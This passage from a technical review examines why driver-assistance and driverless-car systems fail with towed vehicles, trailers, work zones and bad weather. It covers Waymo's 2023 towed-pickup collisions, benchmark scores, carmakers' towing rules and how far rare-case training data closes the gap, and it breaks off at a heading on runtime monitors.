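A system can detect a towed vehicle and still hit it by wrongly predicting its movement. On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards. The tow truck was driving straight along a central turning lane, while the pickup stuck out at an angle into the lane to the right. A driverless Waymo car came up from behind in that lane, and its front left corner hit the pickup. The tow truck carried on, and a few minutes later a second driverless Waymo car hit the same pickup. Neither car had passengers, the relative speeds were low and nobody was hurt.

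Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2024), filed with NHTSA, describes a towed pickup whose rearmost axle was steered sharply to one side. The pickup was facing backwards, so this was presumably its front axle. The pickup stayed at an angle to the tow truck, whereas an ordinary trailer straightens out after a bend.

Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) attributes the collisions to a "persistent orientation mismatch" that led the cars to predict the pickup's motion incorrectly. Such an error could arise if a prediction model assumes that vehicles travel roughly in line with their length, which is reasonable for most vehicles. For example, if a towed vehicle moves at 25 mph while angled 20 degrees from its direction of travel, a model that projects it along its length will place it 3.8 m to the side of its actual path after one second. That is slightly more than a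 lane's width, so the software could predict that the vehicle will leave its lane when it is staying in it. Waymo has not published the real angle, the speeds or how its model works.

The evidence suggests that the failure was in prediction rather than sensing. It does not show whether the model had been trained on too few such tows or whether its developers had built in an assumption that vehicles travel in the direction they face. The section of the filing on the cause is blank. Waymo began installing a fix nine days after the collisions and finished on 12 January 2024. The recall covered 444 vehicles, all of which already had the new software.

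Waymo called the arrangement exceptionally rare, and its cars had driven more than 10 million driverless miles by the time of the recall. That rarity did little to protect the second car, which was running the same software when it encountered the same pickup that day. A driver supervising an assistance system might have seen the tow truck and understood at once why the pickup was crooked.

### Why detectors score lower on trailers than on cars

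*MambaFusion* (2026) describes a detector that combines cameras with lidar. Its average precision on the nuScenes validation set varies widely by class:

| Class | Average precision |
|---|---|
| Car | 90.1 |
| Bicycle | 82.9 |
| Bus | 76.2 |
| Truck | 69.8 |
| Trailer | 49.3 |

Other models also detect trailers poorly. *nuCarla* (2025), which presents a simulated dataset, cites a trailer score of 17.2 for the camera-only model BEVFormer. The dataset has no trailer class, which is one reason models average higher scores on it than on nuScenes. In *Li-ViP3D++* (2026), a system that detects objects and forecasts their movement scored 71.7 for detecting cars and 22.7 for detecting trailers. Its forecasting score was 0.532 for cars and 0.131 for trailers, and two earlier versions scored zero on trailers.

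*Li-ViP3D++* attributes the differences largely to frequency, since cars make up 42 per cent of the labels and trailers 2 per cent. That is hard to accept as the main explanation, because bicycles account for only 1 per cent of the labels and MambaFusion still scores 82.9 on them. The leading detectors of 2019 scored far lower on bicycles in the same dataset, so better models and combined sensors must have made up for much of their rarity.

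The scoring method penalises long vehicles. Under the nuScenes rules, as described in *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026), a detection counts if the centre of its box lies within a set distance of the true centre, and the final score averages the results for limits of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 m. If a detector locates a vehicle's rear correctly but misjudges its length by 30 per cent, the centre of the box is off by 0.7 m for a 4.5 m car, and the detection fails only the strictest limit. For a 14 m trailer, the centre is off by 2.1 m and the detection fails three of the four. A score of 49.3 therefore does not mean that the detector misses half of all trailers. The detector may still locate a trailer's rear correctly, which is what a following car mainly needs to know.

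Length cannot be the whole explanation either, because buses are long and score 76.2. But buses come in fairly standard sizes, whereas the trailer class ranges from small car trailers to full-length semitrailers. A detector directly behind a trailer may also get little information about its length. Detectors seem to have trouble with trailers' heading too. *MambaFusion* lists an average heading error of 0.620 radians (36 degrees) for trailers and 0.055 (3 degrees) for cars, but these figures do not fit the overall average in the same paper, so the exact values are doubtful.

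Distance matters for every class. Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, ran a camera detector and a lidar detector separately on nuScenes. Both failed to place an acceptable box on 5.2 per cent of objects within 10 m, and on 35.2 per cent of those between 30 and 50 m away. For distance to explain the trailer gap, the dataset's trailers would have to be much farther away than its cars. The benchmark applies the same 50 m limit to both, which makes so large a difference unlikely. (Bicycles have a small advantage here, because the limit for them is 40 m.)

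Size and variety of shape therefore seem to explain the gap better than frequency does, though nobody appears to have separated these factors in a controlled test. Rescoring the same detections by each vehicle's nearest edge instead of its centre would show how much of the gap comes from the scoring.

These scores may also overstate how well systems without lidar perform. Cao and colleagues found that the lidar detector alone located 24.2 per cent of trucks and the camera detector alone 2.9 per cent. Most driver-assistance cars have no lidar. A 50 m limit is also short for a motorway, since a car at 75 mph covers that distance in 1.5 seconds. The Delray Beach Tesla was about 80 m away when the lorry entered its path.

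Newer datasets recorded from lorries label objects at longer distances. *EviScope* (2026) tests a camera-and-radar detector on one of them, MAN TruckScenes, which evaluates the detection of cars up to 150 m away. *TruckDrive* (2026) provides three-dimensional labels out to 400 m, whereas labels in earlier urban datasets become much sparser beyond 80 m.

### Overturned, jackknifed and flatbed lorries

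The limited public record for 2025 and 2026 appears to contain no investigated crash in which a driver-assistance system met an overturned or jackknifed lorry, an empty flatbed or a lorry with several trailers. This is only weak evidence that such crashes are not happening. Lambert (2026), in *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*, found that Tesla accounts for about 85 per cent of the Level 2 crash reports that carmakers send to NHTSA, nearly 4,000 crashes in all. Tesla withholds the description of events in 99.9 per cent of its reports as confidential business information. It does disclose details such as the place, the month and the speed before the crash, but readers cannot tell from these whether the car hit a trailer.

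All four seem likely to cause trouble. The camera sees only the roof or underside of an overturned lorry, which is also stationary, so a cruise control like Ford's would ignore it at motorway speed. A jackknifed lorry fits badly in a single box. An empty flatbed seen from the side is mostly a thin strip above its wheels, and a second trailer adds another pivot whose angle the software has to estimate. These difficulties don't establish how often current systems fail. The reports from General Motors, Ford, Honda and Toyota would be a practical place to start, because Lambert found that these companies withhold almost none of their descriptions, but they make up at most about 15 per cent of the total.

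## Driving with a trailer attached

When a car is towing a trailer, its driver-assistance software may still steer and brake as if the car were on its own. A shortage of trailers in the training images explains little of this problem, because hitching a trailer changes the vehicle the software controls, not the road ahead. Carmakers disagree about using hands-free systems while towing. Ford rules it out, but GM advertises it as a reason to buy its system.

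### Braking, sway and blocked sensors

Tesla's *Towing and Accessories*, part of the Model 3 manual, allows the car to pull up to 750 kg without trailer brakes. Suppose a 1,800 kg car can brake at 7 m/s² on a dry road. With a 750 kg unbraked trailer, the same tyres have to slow 2,550 kg, and the deceleration falls to 7 × 1,800/2,550, or about 4.9 m/s². From 60 mph, with a reaction time of 1.5 seconds, the stopping distance grows from 92 m to 113 m. (This ignores the small amount of extra grip from the trailer's weight on the hitch.) Working trailer brakes remove much of the added distance. Tesla tells drivers to leave at least twice the usual gap to the vehicle ahead, as does Chevrolet's 2025 manual for the Silverado EV pickup.

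Braking harder to shorten the stopping distance is risky. If the car slows more sharply than the trailer, the trailer pushes on the hitch, and when the two are at an angle, it can push the back of the car sideways until they fold together.

A trailer can also sway from side to side, most often because its load sits too far back. The hitch is behind the car's rear axle, so each swing turns the car slightly, and lane centring steers against the turn. If one full swing takes two seconds, a correction based on where the car was half a second earlier pushes the car in the direction it is already moving, which makes the swing larger. Because of this effect, a steering controller tuned for the car alone may work poorly with a trailer attached, although no public evidence shows that lane centring has caused a sway crash.

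The blocked sensors matter most during lane changes, because the software has to check for traffic coming up from behind, where the trailer is. The car and trailer also need a longer gap to move into.

### How far the trailer cuts inside a turn

Suppose a car drives in a steady circle. Let R be the distance from the centre of the circle to the hitch, L the distance from the hitch to the trailer's axle, and r the distance from the centre to the middle of that axle. The trailer's wheels roll forwards without sliding sideways, so the axle always moves along the trailer's length, at a right angle to the line from the axle to the centre. The centre, the axle and the hitch therefore form a right-angled triangle with R as its longest side:

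R² = r² + L², so r = √(R² − L²).

The trailer's axle runs inside the path of the hitch by

R − √(R² − L²).

Engineers call this distance off-tracking. For R = 15 m and L = 10 m, it is 15 − √125, or about 3.8 m, which is wider than a 12-foot motorway lane.

| Radius of the turn | L = 5 m | L = 10 m |
|---|---|---|
| 15 m (street corner) | 0.86 m | 3.8 m |
| 50 m (tight slip road) | 0.25 m | 1.0 m |
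| 500 m (motorway bend) | 0.03 m | 0.10 m |

A trailer 8.5 feet wide has about half a metre to spare on each side of a 12-foot lane. On the tight slip road, the longer trailer would cross the inner line by roughly half a metre if the towing vehicle stayed centred. At a street corner, the formula overestimates how far the trailer cuts inside the towing vehicle's path, because the towing vehicle usually straightens up before the trailer reaches its steady angle.

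Hands-free BlueCruise works only on mapped motorways, so off-tracking would hardly affect it even if Ford allowed towing. Off-tracking matters much more for systems that turn at city junctions, such as Tesla's FSD. When towing, they have to swing wide, as Tesla's manual tells human drivers to do.

### What makers allow while towing

Kia gives the most cautious advice. In *Driver assistance system limitations (Trailer installation and setup)*, from its 2027 manual, it tells drivers to turn driver assistance off when they tow a trailer or fit a carrier, because either can make the car's control less stable. Ford says drivers cannot use BlueCruise while towing. GM's *Hands-free towing, a GM Super Cruise exclusive* (2026) lists about 20 models that can tow hands-free with Super Cruise, the company's driver-assistance system. For Tesla, the table uses *Towing a Trailer*, from the Cybertruck's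 manual.

| | Steering and speed assistance | Automatic lane changes | Automatic emergency braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kia | Driver should switch it off; lane following works only up to about 55 mph | Disabled | No restriction listed for vehicles ahead |
| GM | Hands-free on models with the towing function; driver should switch it off on others | Unavailable | Silverado EV: warnings only, unless the truck has Super Cruise |
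| Ford BlueCruise | Unavailable | Unavailable | Not stated |
| Tesla Cybertruck | Some features may be unavailable | Not stated | Braking force "significantly limited" |

Kia's software allows more than the company advises. The manual's table lists no separate restriction on Highway Driving Assist, which combines steering and speed control, except for lane changes. An owner who tries the system with a caravan attached may find that it works and conclude that Kia approves.

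Tesla's rules for using driver assistance while towing have become less definite. autoevolution reported in early 2024 that the Cybertruck's manual ruled out Autosteer, Tesla's lane-centring function, in Trailer Mode. When Tesla released FSD for the truck that autumn, it did not yet work with a trailer either, according to Teslarati. Tesla's later wording is that some features "may be unavailable", so drivers have to find out which ones.

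The differences in emergency braking reflect the danger of braking hard with a trailer. Tesla warns that sudden braking can make the vehicle and trailer skid or jackknife, which is probably why it limits the braking force. This limit also weakens the response to a stopped car ahead, when the vehicle already needs more room to stop. If a Cybertruck with a trailer brakes too gently to avoid a crash, investigators would have to consider this deliberate limit before blaming the cameras or the training data.

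### How Super Cruise adapts to a trailer

Like Ford, GM once advised against hands-free driving while towing. Carscoops reported that the manual for the 2021 Cadillac Escalade gave this advice for Super Cruise. GM introduced hands-free towing with the 2022 model year. GM says the software calculates the trailer's weight using Newton's second law (force = mass × acceleration) each time the vehicle pulls away.

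For example, if the motors push with a net force of 9,000 newtons and the vehicle accelerates at 1.5 m/s², the total mass is 9,000/1.5 = 6,000 kg, so a pickup that weighs 3,500 kg must be pulling 2,500 kg. But on a 2 per cent uphill slope, the same push would produce only 1.3 m/s², and software that assumed the road was level would overestimate the load by about 900 kg.

GM's engineers say that the software makes a first estimate quickly and keeps refining it, but their account includes no accuracy figures. Chevrolet's manual describes a similar estimate, used to warn of an overloaded truck. It works only after the truck has accelerated enough, and the manual says drivers must never treat it as a substitute for a weighbridge.

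Steering also has to adapt to the trailer. GM's *How machine learning makes Super Cruise smarter every day*, published in February 2025, describes a model that learns how a trailer changes the vehicle's response to the steering wheel and uses this to keep the vehicle and trailer in the lane. This is a rare example of a maker's system learning the vehicle's own behaviour while driving, so the trailer does not have to resemble one in a training set. GM still switches off automatic lane changes while towing, which suggests that it considers the blocked view or the extra length a harder problem than steering within a lane.

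### Undetected trailers, carriers and wiring faults

All these adjustments depend on the car detecting the trailer. Usually, the car registers an electrical connection when the driver plugs in the cable for the trailer's lights. In GM's vehicles, according to GM TechLink's *Trailering App Functionality and Diagnostic Tips*, a control module also sends pulses through the lighting circuits to check that the trailer is still connected. GM states that the vehicle's sensors can detect a trailer without an electrical connection and adjust Super Cruise. Chevrolet says this requires a compatible trailer and that the driver must have the trailering system activated.

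Detection by cable can fail in several ways.

- **No working lights.** Fisker's *Trailer Mode*, an archived manual page for the Ocean electric car, warns that the car will not detect a trailer whose brake lights are missing or defective. Trailer Mode then never starts.
- **A carrier instead of a trailer.** When someone plugs in a bicycle rack with lights, a Tesla registers the connection but leaves Trailer Mode off. That suits the braking, because there is nothing to tow. The rack may still cover the rear camera and sensors, and Tesla warns that some assistance features may then not work as expected. A rack without a plug gives the car no electrical signal at all.
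- **A hitch from another maker.** The Drive's *Tesla Won’t Sell Its ‘Trailer Mode’ Software to Owners With Aftermarket Tow* reports that Tesla refused the software to several owners who had fitted other companies' hitches, citing liability and warranty limits. Their cars can still tow, but without the longer following distance or the gentler emergency braking.
- **A wiring fault.** Tesla shows a red icon when it detects a faulty connection to the trailer's lights. On the Model 3, however, a blown fuse can put out those lights with no warning.

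If a car doesn't detect its trailer, it uses the same settings as when driving without one. Cruise control keeps its usual following distance, and emergency braking can apply its full force. Tesla tells drivers not to rely on automatic detection and to check that Trailer Mode is on before setting off.

The opposite error can happen after the trip. The Cybertruck leaves Trailer Mode when the driver unplugs the trailer, but the Model 3 stays in it until the driver switches it off by hand. A Model 3 owner who forgets may drive for days with limited emergency braking and nothing on the hitch. Kia likewise keeps the trailer setting after a restart, and warns that a wrong setting or a loose connector could lead to an accident. These are faults of detection and design, and better perception of the road ahead would fix none of them. (Switches that block assistance when a trailer is present come up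 again under "Restricting use to tested conditions and reporting failures".)

### Articulated trucks and the view from the cab

The trailer makes up most of an articulated truck and hides much of the surroundings from sensors on the cab. In *TruckV2X*, Xie, Song and colleagues (2025) measured how much of the view is blocked, using a simulated tractor with a 14.25 m trailer in the driving simulator CARLA. The study concerns driverless trucks, but a trailer blocks the view from cab sensors in the same way on a truck with driver assistance.

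Less than 30 per cent of the area within 30 m of a passenger car is hidden from view. For a truck driving straight, the hidden area is about 1.5 times as large. In a 90-degree turn, the hidden share exceeds 70 per cent because the trailer swings across the view. The trailer typically conceals up to 10 road users and other objects from the tractor's sensors on a straight road, and 20 to 30 in turns.

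Sensors on the trailer can fill in much of this. Xie and colleagues pooled lidar points from the tractor and trailer, which raised average precision for cars and vans from 58.8 to 76.7 when a loosely fitting box counted as a detection. When the box had to fit closely, pooling the points gave 48.0, while merging processed features from the two units gave 60.7. The researchers suspect that small errors in the trailer's position relative to the tractor misaligned the points, which would blur the outline of a car more than that of a lorry. The simulations lack varied weather and sensor noise, so the gains would probably be smaller on a real road.

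### What a wrong hitch angle does to detection

To locate an object, the software has to know each camera's position and direction. Carmakers measure these once, since a car's cameras do not move relative to one another. Cameras at the back of a trailer move relative to the car whenever the hitch turns. If the software's estimate of the hitch angle is off by 5 degrees, a camera 14 m behind the hitch is about 1.2 m from its assumed position, and an object 50 m from that camera appears another 4.4 m out of place.

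In *Mind the Hitch*, Zhu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested the effect on a simulated truck with three cameras on the cab and three at the rear of the trailer. Their dataset has 87 scenes from eight virtual towns in the CARLA simulator, and the truck is turning in 38 per cent of the labelled frames. They trained a network to estimate the position of the trailer's cameras from the six images, then passed its estimates to BEVFormer, a detector that combines several camera views into a top-down map of the surroundings.

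| Position used for the trailer's cameras | Camera-position error | Average precision (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| None (cab cameras only) | – | 0.049 |
| Fixed, as if the truck were rigid | 1.28 m | 0.058 |
| Estimated continuously from the images | 0.45 m | 0.103 |
| True position from the simulator | 0 | 0.129 |

The three extra cameras were almost useless with a fixed position. Continuous estimation recovered about 63 per cent of the difference between the fixed and true positions. The detector and the scenes were the same in both cases, so the loss must have come from the wrong geometry. Using satellite positioning and motion sensors on both units gave an error of 1.38 m, no better than assuming a rigid truck.

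Even with true positions, 0.129 is a very low score. Zhu and colleagues explain that BEVFormer was designed for rigid vehicles with fixed cameras, whereas a truck has high, tilted cameras on the cab and moving ones on the trailer. The moving cameras are probably the smaller part of the problem. In a breakdown by manoeuvre, which evidently uses a different average, the detector with true positions scored 0.069 when the truck drove straight and 0.051 to 0.066 when it turned. If the trailer's movement at the hitch were the main obstacle, straight driving should have scored far higher.

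Strict scoring does not explain the low result either, because even the most generous of the four nuScenes distance limits, 4 m, gave only 0.21. The unusual viewpoint from the cab and the small dataset remain likely causes, but the experiment does not separate their effects. A gap in the training data may well contribute, as may the use of a detector built for a different kind of vehicle.

The method is also too slow to use while driving. It takes 1.2 seconds to process each set of images on a workstation graphics card, and a truck at 65 mph covers 35 m in that time. At low speed, where the hitch turns fastest, the estimate would be out of date by the time the software used it.

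### Which trailers have developers tested?

A haulage tractor may pull a box trailer one day and a tanker the next, and the trailers often belong to another company. Trailers differ in length, load and response to steering, and Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their simulation covers only part of this variety. Real recordings do not yet cover the rest. MAN TruckScenes, the first large public dataset recorded from heavy trucks, has sensors only on the tractor, according to Xie and colleagues, and treats tractor and trailer as one rigid body, according to Zhu and colleagues. Researchers therefore cannot use it to test how well a system works when cameras on the trailer move relative to the tractor.

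Most truck datasets are proprietary, so outsiders cannot use them to check which trailer types a system has been tested with. A general claim to have tested "trailers" would be of little use, since off-tracking alone roughly quadruples when the distance from hitch to axle doubles. Ford's description of its blind-spot warning for pickups is more useful because it specifies conventional trailers up to 33 feet long and 9 feet wide. The function turns itself off if the driver selects a fifth-wheel or gooseneck trailer, the two types that attach over the truck's bed.

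## Whether adding rare cases to the training data closes the gap

If a shortage of rare scenes causes a failure, adding such scenes to the training data should make that failure less frequent. Developers can repeat the rare examples they already have, give them more weight, search fleet recordings for more, or generate artificial ones. In published tests, extra examples usually help, especially in work zones filmed in good light, but much of the gap tends to remain.

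### Repeating or reweighting existing examples

Oversampling means showing a network rare frames more often than they occur in the training data. Repeating each of BDD100K's 130 foggy training images 290 times would make fog as common as clear weather. Reweighting multiplies the loss on each foggy frame. Both methods change the gradient in the same way on average, but with reweighting most batches still contain no fog, and the few foggy frames cause large, erratic adjustments to the network.

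Weights in exact inverse proportion to frequency can be too extreme, because examples of a common class overlap and each new one adds less information. Cui, Jia and colleagues (2019), in *Class-Balanced Loss Based on Effective Number of Samples*, proposed a milder weight for a class with *n* examples:

w = (1 − β) / (1 − βⁿ)

The engineer chooses β between 0 and 1. At 0, every example has the same weight, and as β approaches 1, the weight approaches 1/n. With β = 0.999, a foggy image in BDD100K would count about 8 times as much as a clear one, and with β = 0.9999, it would count about 76 times as much.

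In the day-and-night experiment by Yu and colleagues, training on a random mixture of images instead of daytime images raised average precision by 2.4 points outside daylight and lowered it by 1.1 points by day. Oversampling would probably help less, because it only repeats old night images, while the mixture contained new ones.

### Searching fleet recordings

A single vehicle can record terabytes of data per hour, according to *SMc2f* (2026), far more than people can search by hand. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *nuReasoning*, describe an automated search of recordings from Motional, a company that develops driverless cars:

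1. Software cuts the recordings into 30-second clips.
2. A vision-language model, which is a network trained on images and text, rates each clip's difficulty from 1 to 10 and names the type of scene. An odd object counts only if it made the car change its behaviour.
3. Human experts check every clip rated 5 or higher. They confirmed about 82 per cent.
4. The experts mark the moment of decision and keep the 10 seconds on either side.

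The result is 20,000 clips of rare or difficult driving. To test their value, the researchers trained the same planning network on different data. For comparison, they used NAVSIM, which consists mostly of ordinary driving. Each test has its own 100-point scale, so scores are comparable only within a column.

| Training data | Score on rare scenes | Score on NAVSIM |
|---|---|---|
| NAVSIM | 52.6 | 82.0 |
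| Rare clips, recorded paths only | 65.0 | – |
| Rare clips, with added explanations of each decision | 73.1 | 72.7 |

Training on rare clips raised the rare-scene score by 12 points, and adding explanations raised it by another 8. But the network trained only on rare clips scored 9 points lower on ordinary driving than the one trained on NAVSIM. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that some of each difference may come from the cameras and test procedures. A carmaker would train on both kinds of data, which should avoid much of the drop on ordinary driving.

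The researchers also limited work zones to 20 per cent of the training clips, and the rare-scene score fell from 73.1 to 68.1. This suggests the work-zone clips were useful, but the limit also left the network with less data overall, which could account for some or all of the drop.

The best evidence on unusual vehicles comes from recordings by Waymo's driverless fleet. *Improving the Intra-class Long-tail in 3D Detection via Rare Example Mining* (2022) describes a method that scores how unusual each detected vehicle looks and sends the most unusual ones to human labellers. Flatbed trailers were among the rarest objects. Vehicles longer than 7 m made up about 32 per cent of the method's selections, compared with 2.6 per cent of a random selection.

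With about 16 per cent of the human labels, the mining method matched a detector trained on all of them. That detector scored 0.900 on ordinary-sized vehicles but only 0.602 on large ones. Mining therefore saved most of the labelling work, but even full labelling left a gap of about 0.3 between the two sizes.

The choice of examples matters. When the researchers chose training examples of vehicles that the detector had got wrong or was unsure about, accuracy barely improved. Many of these vehicles were far away or mostly hidden, so the lidar had recorded few points on them. More examples can help the detector recognize an unfamiliar flatbed, but not a vehicle that the lidar hardly registered.

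### Generating artificial scenes

Developers can also turn a clear recording into a foggy or snowy one. *Cosmos-Drive-Dreams* (Ren, Lu and colleagues, 2025), a project of the chipmaker NVIDIA, starts from a clip whose map and vehicles are labelled. A language model rewrites the clip's description with different weather, and a video generator produces new footage with the same layout, so the original labels still apply. The researchers trained a vehicle detector on real clips alone and on real clips plus an equal number of generated ones. They scored the results with a form of average precision that tolerates some error in distance.

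| Training clips | All conditions | Fog | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 real | 19.0 | 16.7 | 2.3 |
| 2,000 real, plus generated | 21.3 | 19.5 | 1.8 |
| 20,000 real | 30.7 | 27.2 | 3.5 |
| 20,000 real, plus generated | 32.8 | 28.9 | 3.9 |

Generated clips improved detection in fog, but ten times as much real footage improved it almost four times as much. The generated clips also improved detection in other conditions, so detection in fog still lagged by about as much as before. On recordings from Waymo's driverless fleet, the same method raised the score in extreme weather from 46.8 to 47.8 but lowered the overall score from 44.6 to 43.9. Half as many generated clips gave nearly the same gain in extreme weather without lowering the overall score.

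A simple image filter that imitates rain, fog and darkness may provide much of the benefit of generated video. In a lane-detection test by Ren and colleagues, the F1 score in fog was 0.524 after training on real clips alone, 0.551 with filtered copies added and 0.573 with generated video added.

Some reported benefits of synthetic data come from longer training. Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Driving World Model as Synthetic Data Generator for Perception Tasks*, point out that earlier studies often trained on synthetic data and then on real data, which doubled the training time. A detector trained for twice the usual time on real nuScenes images alone scored 38.4, while earlier methods with synthetic data scored 35.4 to 38.1. Zeng and colleagues' method inserts new objects into real videos. With only 420 added samples, it raised the score from 34.5 to 36.1 after normal training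 and from 38.4 to 38.7 after doubled training. These scores are averages over all classes, so the gain on rare objects could be larger.

*Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions* (2025) reports a similarly modest effect on ACDC, a benchmark of images showing fog, night, rain and snow. Its best method for generating bad-weather images from clear ones improved pixel labelling by 1.85 per cent in relative terms. Either the artificial images lacked something that real ones contain, or the model had few errors that more such images could fix.

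### Dash2Sim: from a dashcam video to a simulation

Ordinary drivers film far more work zones than any test fleet visits. Ghosh and colleagues' Dash2Sim turns these videos into scenes in which a planner can drive.

1. **Recover the car's path.** A single camera moving forwards cannot easily distinguish a small, near scene from a large, distant one. The software finds street-level photographs of the same place whose positions are known, matches them to the video and uses them to fix the scale. In a trial on nuScenes recordings, this worked in every scene. Without the photographs, reconstruction succeeded in 43 per cent.
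2. **Estimate the distance** to the surface shown at each pixel.
3. **Track the objects.** The software follows vehicles, people, cones and signs through the video and places each in a three-dimensional box.
4. **Add a map.** The lanes come from OpenStreetMap, a public map that usually shows the road as it was before the roadworks.
5. **Check the scene.** The simulator replays the human driver's path as if a planner had chosen it. Only scenes in which that drive scores above 90 out of 100 enter the simulation benchmark.

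The researchers recovered 4,244 scenes from 4,375 videos, and 2,201 of those scenes passed the final check. They set aside 512 for testing. In each simulation, a planner drives for 15 seconds and is scored on avoiding collisions, staying on the permitted road, making progress, driving smoothly and obeying the speed limit. Under the standard score, only the lanes along the human driver's route count as permitted.

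| Planner | Standard score | Any mapped lane permitted | Moving traffic removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlanTF (learned) | 17.7 | 22.9 | 18.3 |
| Diffusion Planner (learned) | 24.0 | 30.9 | 32.2 |
| Pluto (learned) | 32.7 | 43.0 | 31.0 |
| PDM-Closed (rules) | 53.0 | 57.4 | 56.4 |
| Pluto with added rules | 57.5 | 68.8 | 62.2 |

Removing all other traffic barely helped most planners, so the layout of the work zone must cause most of the difficulty. The middle column gives the fairest comparison with people, because the check in step 5 also permitted any mapped lane. The best planner scored 68.8 on scenes where the human drive had scored above 90.

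The researchers then trained PlanTF on up to 1,689 of the recovered work-zone scenes, and its score rose to nearly that of Diffusion Planner, about 24. This small set of relevant scenes helped PlanTF more than the million ordinary scenarios behind its original score. But the rule-based planner, which used no work-zone training data, still scored more than twice as high. The retrained PlanTF also made more progress along the road, but it collided and left the permitted lanes more often.

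The gains were larger for OneVL, a model that predicts a path directly from a camera image. After training on 3,732 work-zone scenes, its average error over the next four seconds fell from 1.39 m to 0.81 m, and its sideways error fell from 0.31 m to 0.11 m. Training on scenes from Los Angeles alone gave about three-quarters of the improvement in average error and helped in 15 of the other 16 cities. Adding more cities beyond ten made little difference.

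This is the strongest evidence in the public tests that missing data causes work-zone errors, because the network and the test scenes stayed the same. It does not show whether the retrained model got worse on ordinary roads. OneVL only predicted paths and never had to recover from its own mistakes. The simulated scores are also weaker evidence because the recovered scenes can sit 3 to 9 m from their true map position, which is enough to put a car in the wrong lane.

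### Can large pretrained models replace rare examples?

A vision-language model may have learned about flooded roads, overturned lorries and police hand signals from pictures and text on the internet. If that knowledge carried over to driving, a carmaker would need fewer recordings of these situations.

HERMES, the driving model by Tang and colleagues, uses this knowledge indirectly. A large model examines eight camera views and writes a description of the hazards and a suggested plan. A smaller network combines this text with the images and the car's recent motion to predict a path. The test scenes come from a collection of rare events recorded by Waymo's driverless fleet. (Estimates of their rarity differ tenfold: *MTR-VP* (2025) quotes Waymo as putting it below 0.003 per cent of daily driving, whereas Ghosh and colleagues give 0.03 per cent.)

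HERMES scored 7.39 on a measure based on human ratings of driving, ahead of 7.17 for the next-best system. In construction scenes it scored 7.66, against 7.46 for the best competitor. In a separate test on validation scenes, removing the written descriptions lowered the score from 6.81 to 6.21. The average error in predicted position after five seconds hardly changed, at 4.82 m without the descriptions and 4.81 m with them.

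HERMES trained on 2,037 segments of rare driving, so these results do not show that pretrained knowledge replaces rare examples. People had also checked the descriptions for the validation scenes, so the drop from 6.81 to 6.21 probably overstates how much such text would help a car that had to use it unchecked.

Huang and colleagues found that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, without training on rare clips, chose the right driving decision in 54.9 per cent of questions about rare scenes and located objects accurately enough in 2.4 per cent. Qwen3.5-4B, a much smaller model, reached 78.4 per cent on decisions and 46.4 per cent on locating objects after training on such clips. General knowledge evidently helps a model describe a scene more than it helps it measure distances. Even after training, almost no model could predict another road user's path over five seconds to within a metre.

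Written reasoning did not make up for missing examples either. Before its work-zone training, the version of OneVL that explains its decisions often wrote that nothing needed attention while it was passing cones, and its average path error was larger than that of the version without explanations. In tests by Huang and colleagues, writing out the reasoning while driving did not improve the score, and it raised the computing time from 0.2 to 1.7 seconds, long enough for a car at 75 mph to travel 57 m.

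Training on driving data can also erase some of the knowledge that makes a pretrained model useful. In *The Blind Spot of Adaptation*, Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked models to name the important objects in 1,000 rare scenes. InternVL3-8B, a general model, scored 55.2 out of 100. RecogDrive-8B, a driving model built from it, scored 41.3 and left out kerbs and rocks that InternVL3-8B had mentioned. Leaving another model's original network unchanged and adding small specialist modules reduced the loss, but that model still kept only 79 per cent of its original score. The test grades written answers, so a model that fails to mention a rock might still steer around it.

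### What limits extra data

Artificial sensor data can differ from real data in ways that a detector learns to exploit. The problem is worse for lidar than for cameras. The survey *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (2026) describes substantial differences between real lidar points and points generated from scratch. Generated camera scenes can also be implausible. One example prompt from Ren and colleagues describes a suburban street with snow on its palm trees.

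Labels are least reliable in the scenes where developers most need them. In the work by Huang and colleagues, human reviewers agreed with 85 per cent of the automatic explanations of a driver's decision, but with only 76 per cent of the judgements about whether another action would have been safe. The reviewers corrected the errors they found. A search for unusual objects also finds wrongly labelled ones, as happened with the Waymo recordings, and giving rare examples extra weight multiplies the effect of their errors. Generated fog may hide a car that is still labelled, which would teach a detector to report vehicles that are not visible.

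Overfitting especially limits how much oversampling can help, because repeating the same 130 foggy images hundreds of times makes them easier for the model to memorise without adding any new streets or vehicles.

There are too many combinations of conditions to collect examples of them all. Five kinds of weather, three levels of light, 20 work-zone layouts and ten types of trailer make 3,000 combinations. At 100 clips each, that is 300,000 clips, 15 times as many as Huang's team assembled. The results from Los Angeles show that a network does not need to be trained on every combination, but its performance on the missing ones is uncertain. Dash2Sim's scenes, for instance, are all from daytime and good weather, so they cannot be used to test how a planner handles roadworks in rain. *CLAP* (2026) describes full coverage as impractical and proposes correcting a model for particular places where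 it keeps failing, such as a long-running construction site.

### How much of the gap better data removes

Better data helps most when the camera captures the scene clearly but the model has not learned to drive through it. In Dash2Sim's daytime work zones, training on extra scenes cut OneVL's sideways error by about 65 per cent and its average error by 42 per cent. In the BDD100K test, training on suitable images recovered only a quarter to a third of the accuracy lost outside daylight. Retraining PlanTF closed about a sixth of the gap to the best planner on the standard score. These measures are too different to average, and none comes from a production driver-assistance system, but the results make it unlikely that imbalance in the training data alone explains most failures in rare conditions.

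Extra training examples cannot restore a signal that the sensor never recorded, such as the image of a lorry that fog completely hides from the camera. Radar or a lower speed would help more.

Better recognition also won't change the rules engineers set elsewhere in the software for how the car responds. Waymo's driverless car in San Antonio detected the floodwater before it drove in. If Ford trained its detector on thousands more stopped cars, the detector might become more confident and trigger emergency braking sooner, but the cruise control would still not respond to those cars at motorway speed until Ford changed the rule.

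## Detecting an unfamiliar condition while driving

No training set covers every combination of weather, roadworks and vehicles, so a car needs a way to tell when its models may be wrong. Software that does this, called a runtime monitor, reduces each image or set of detections to a score and raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. The best current monitors recognise dense fog or a strange object in the road quite reliably. They are much worse at identifying when a detector has missed a vehicle, and at motorway speed even a correct alarm may come too late.

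### Checks on the image

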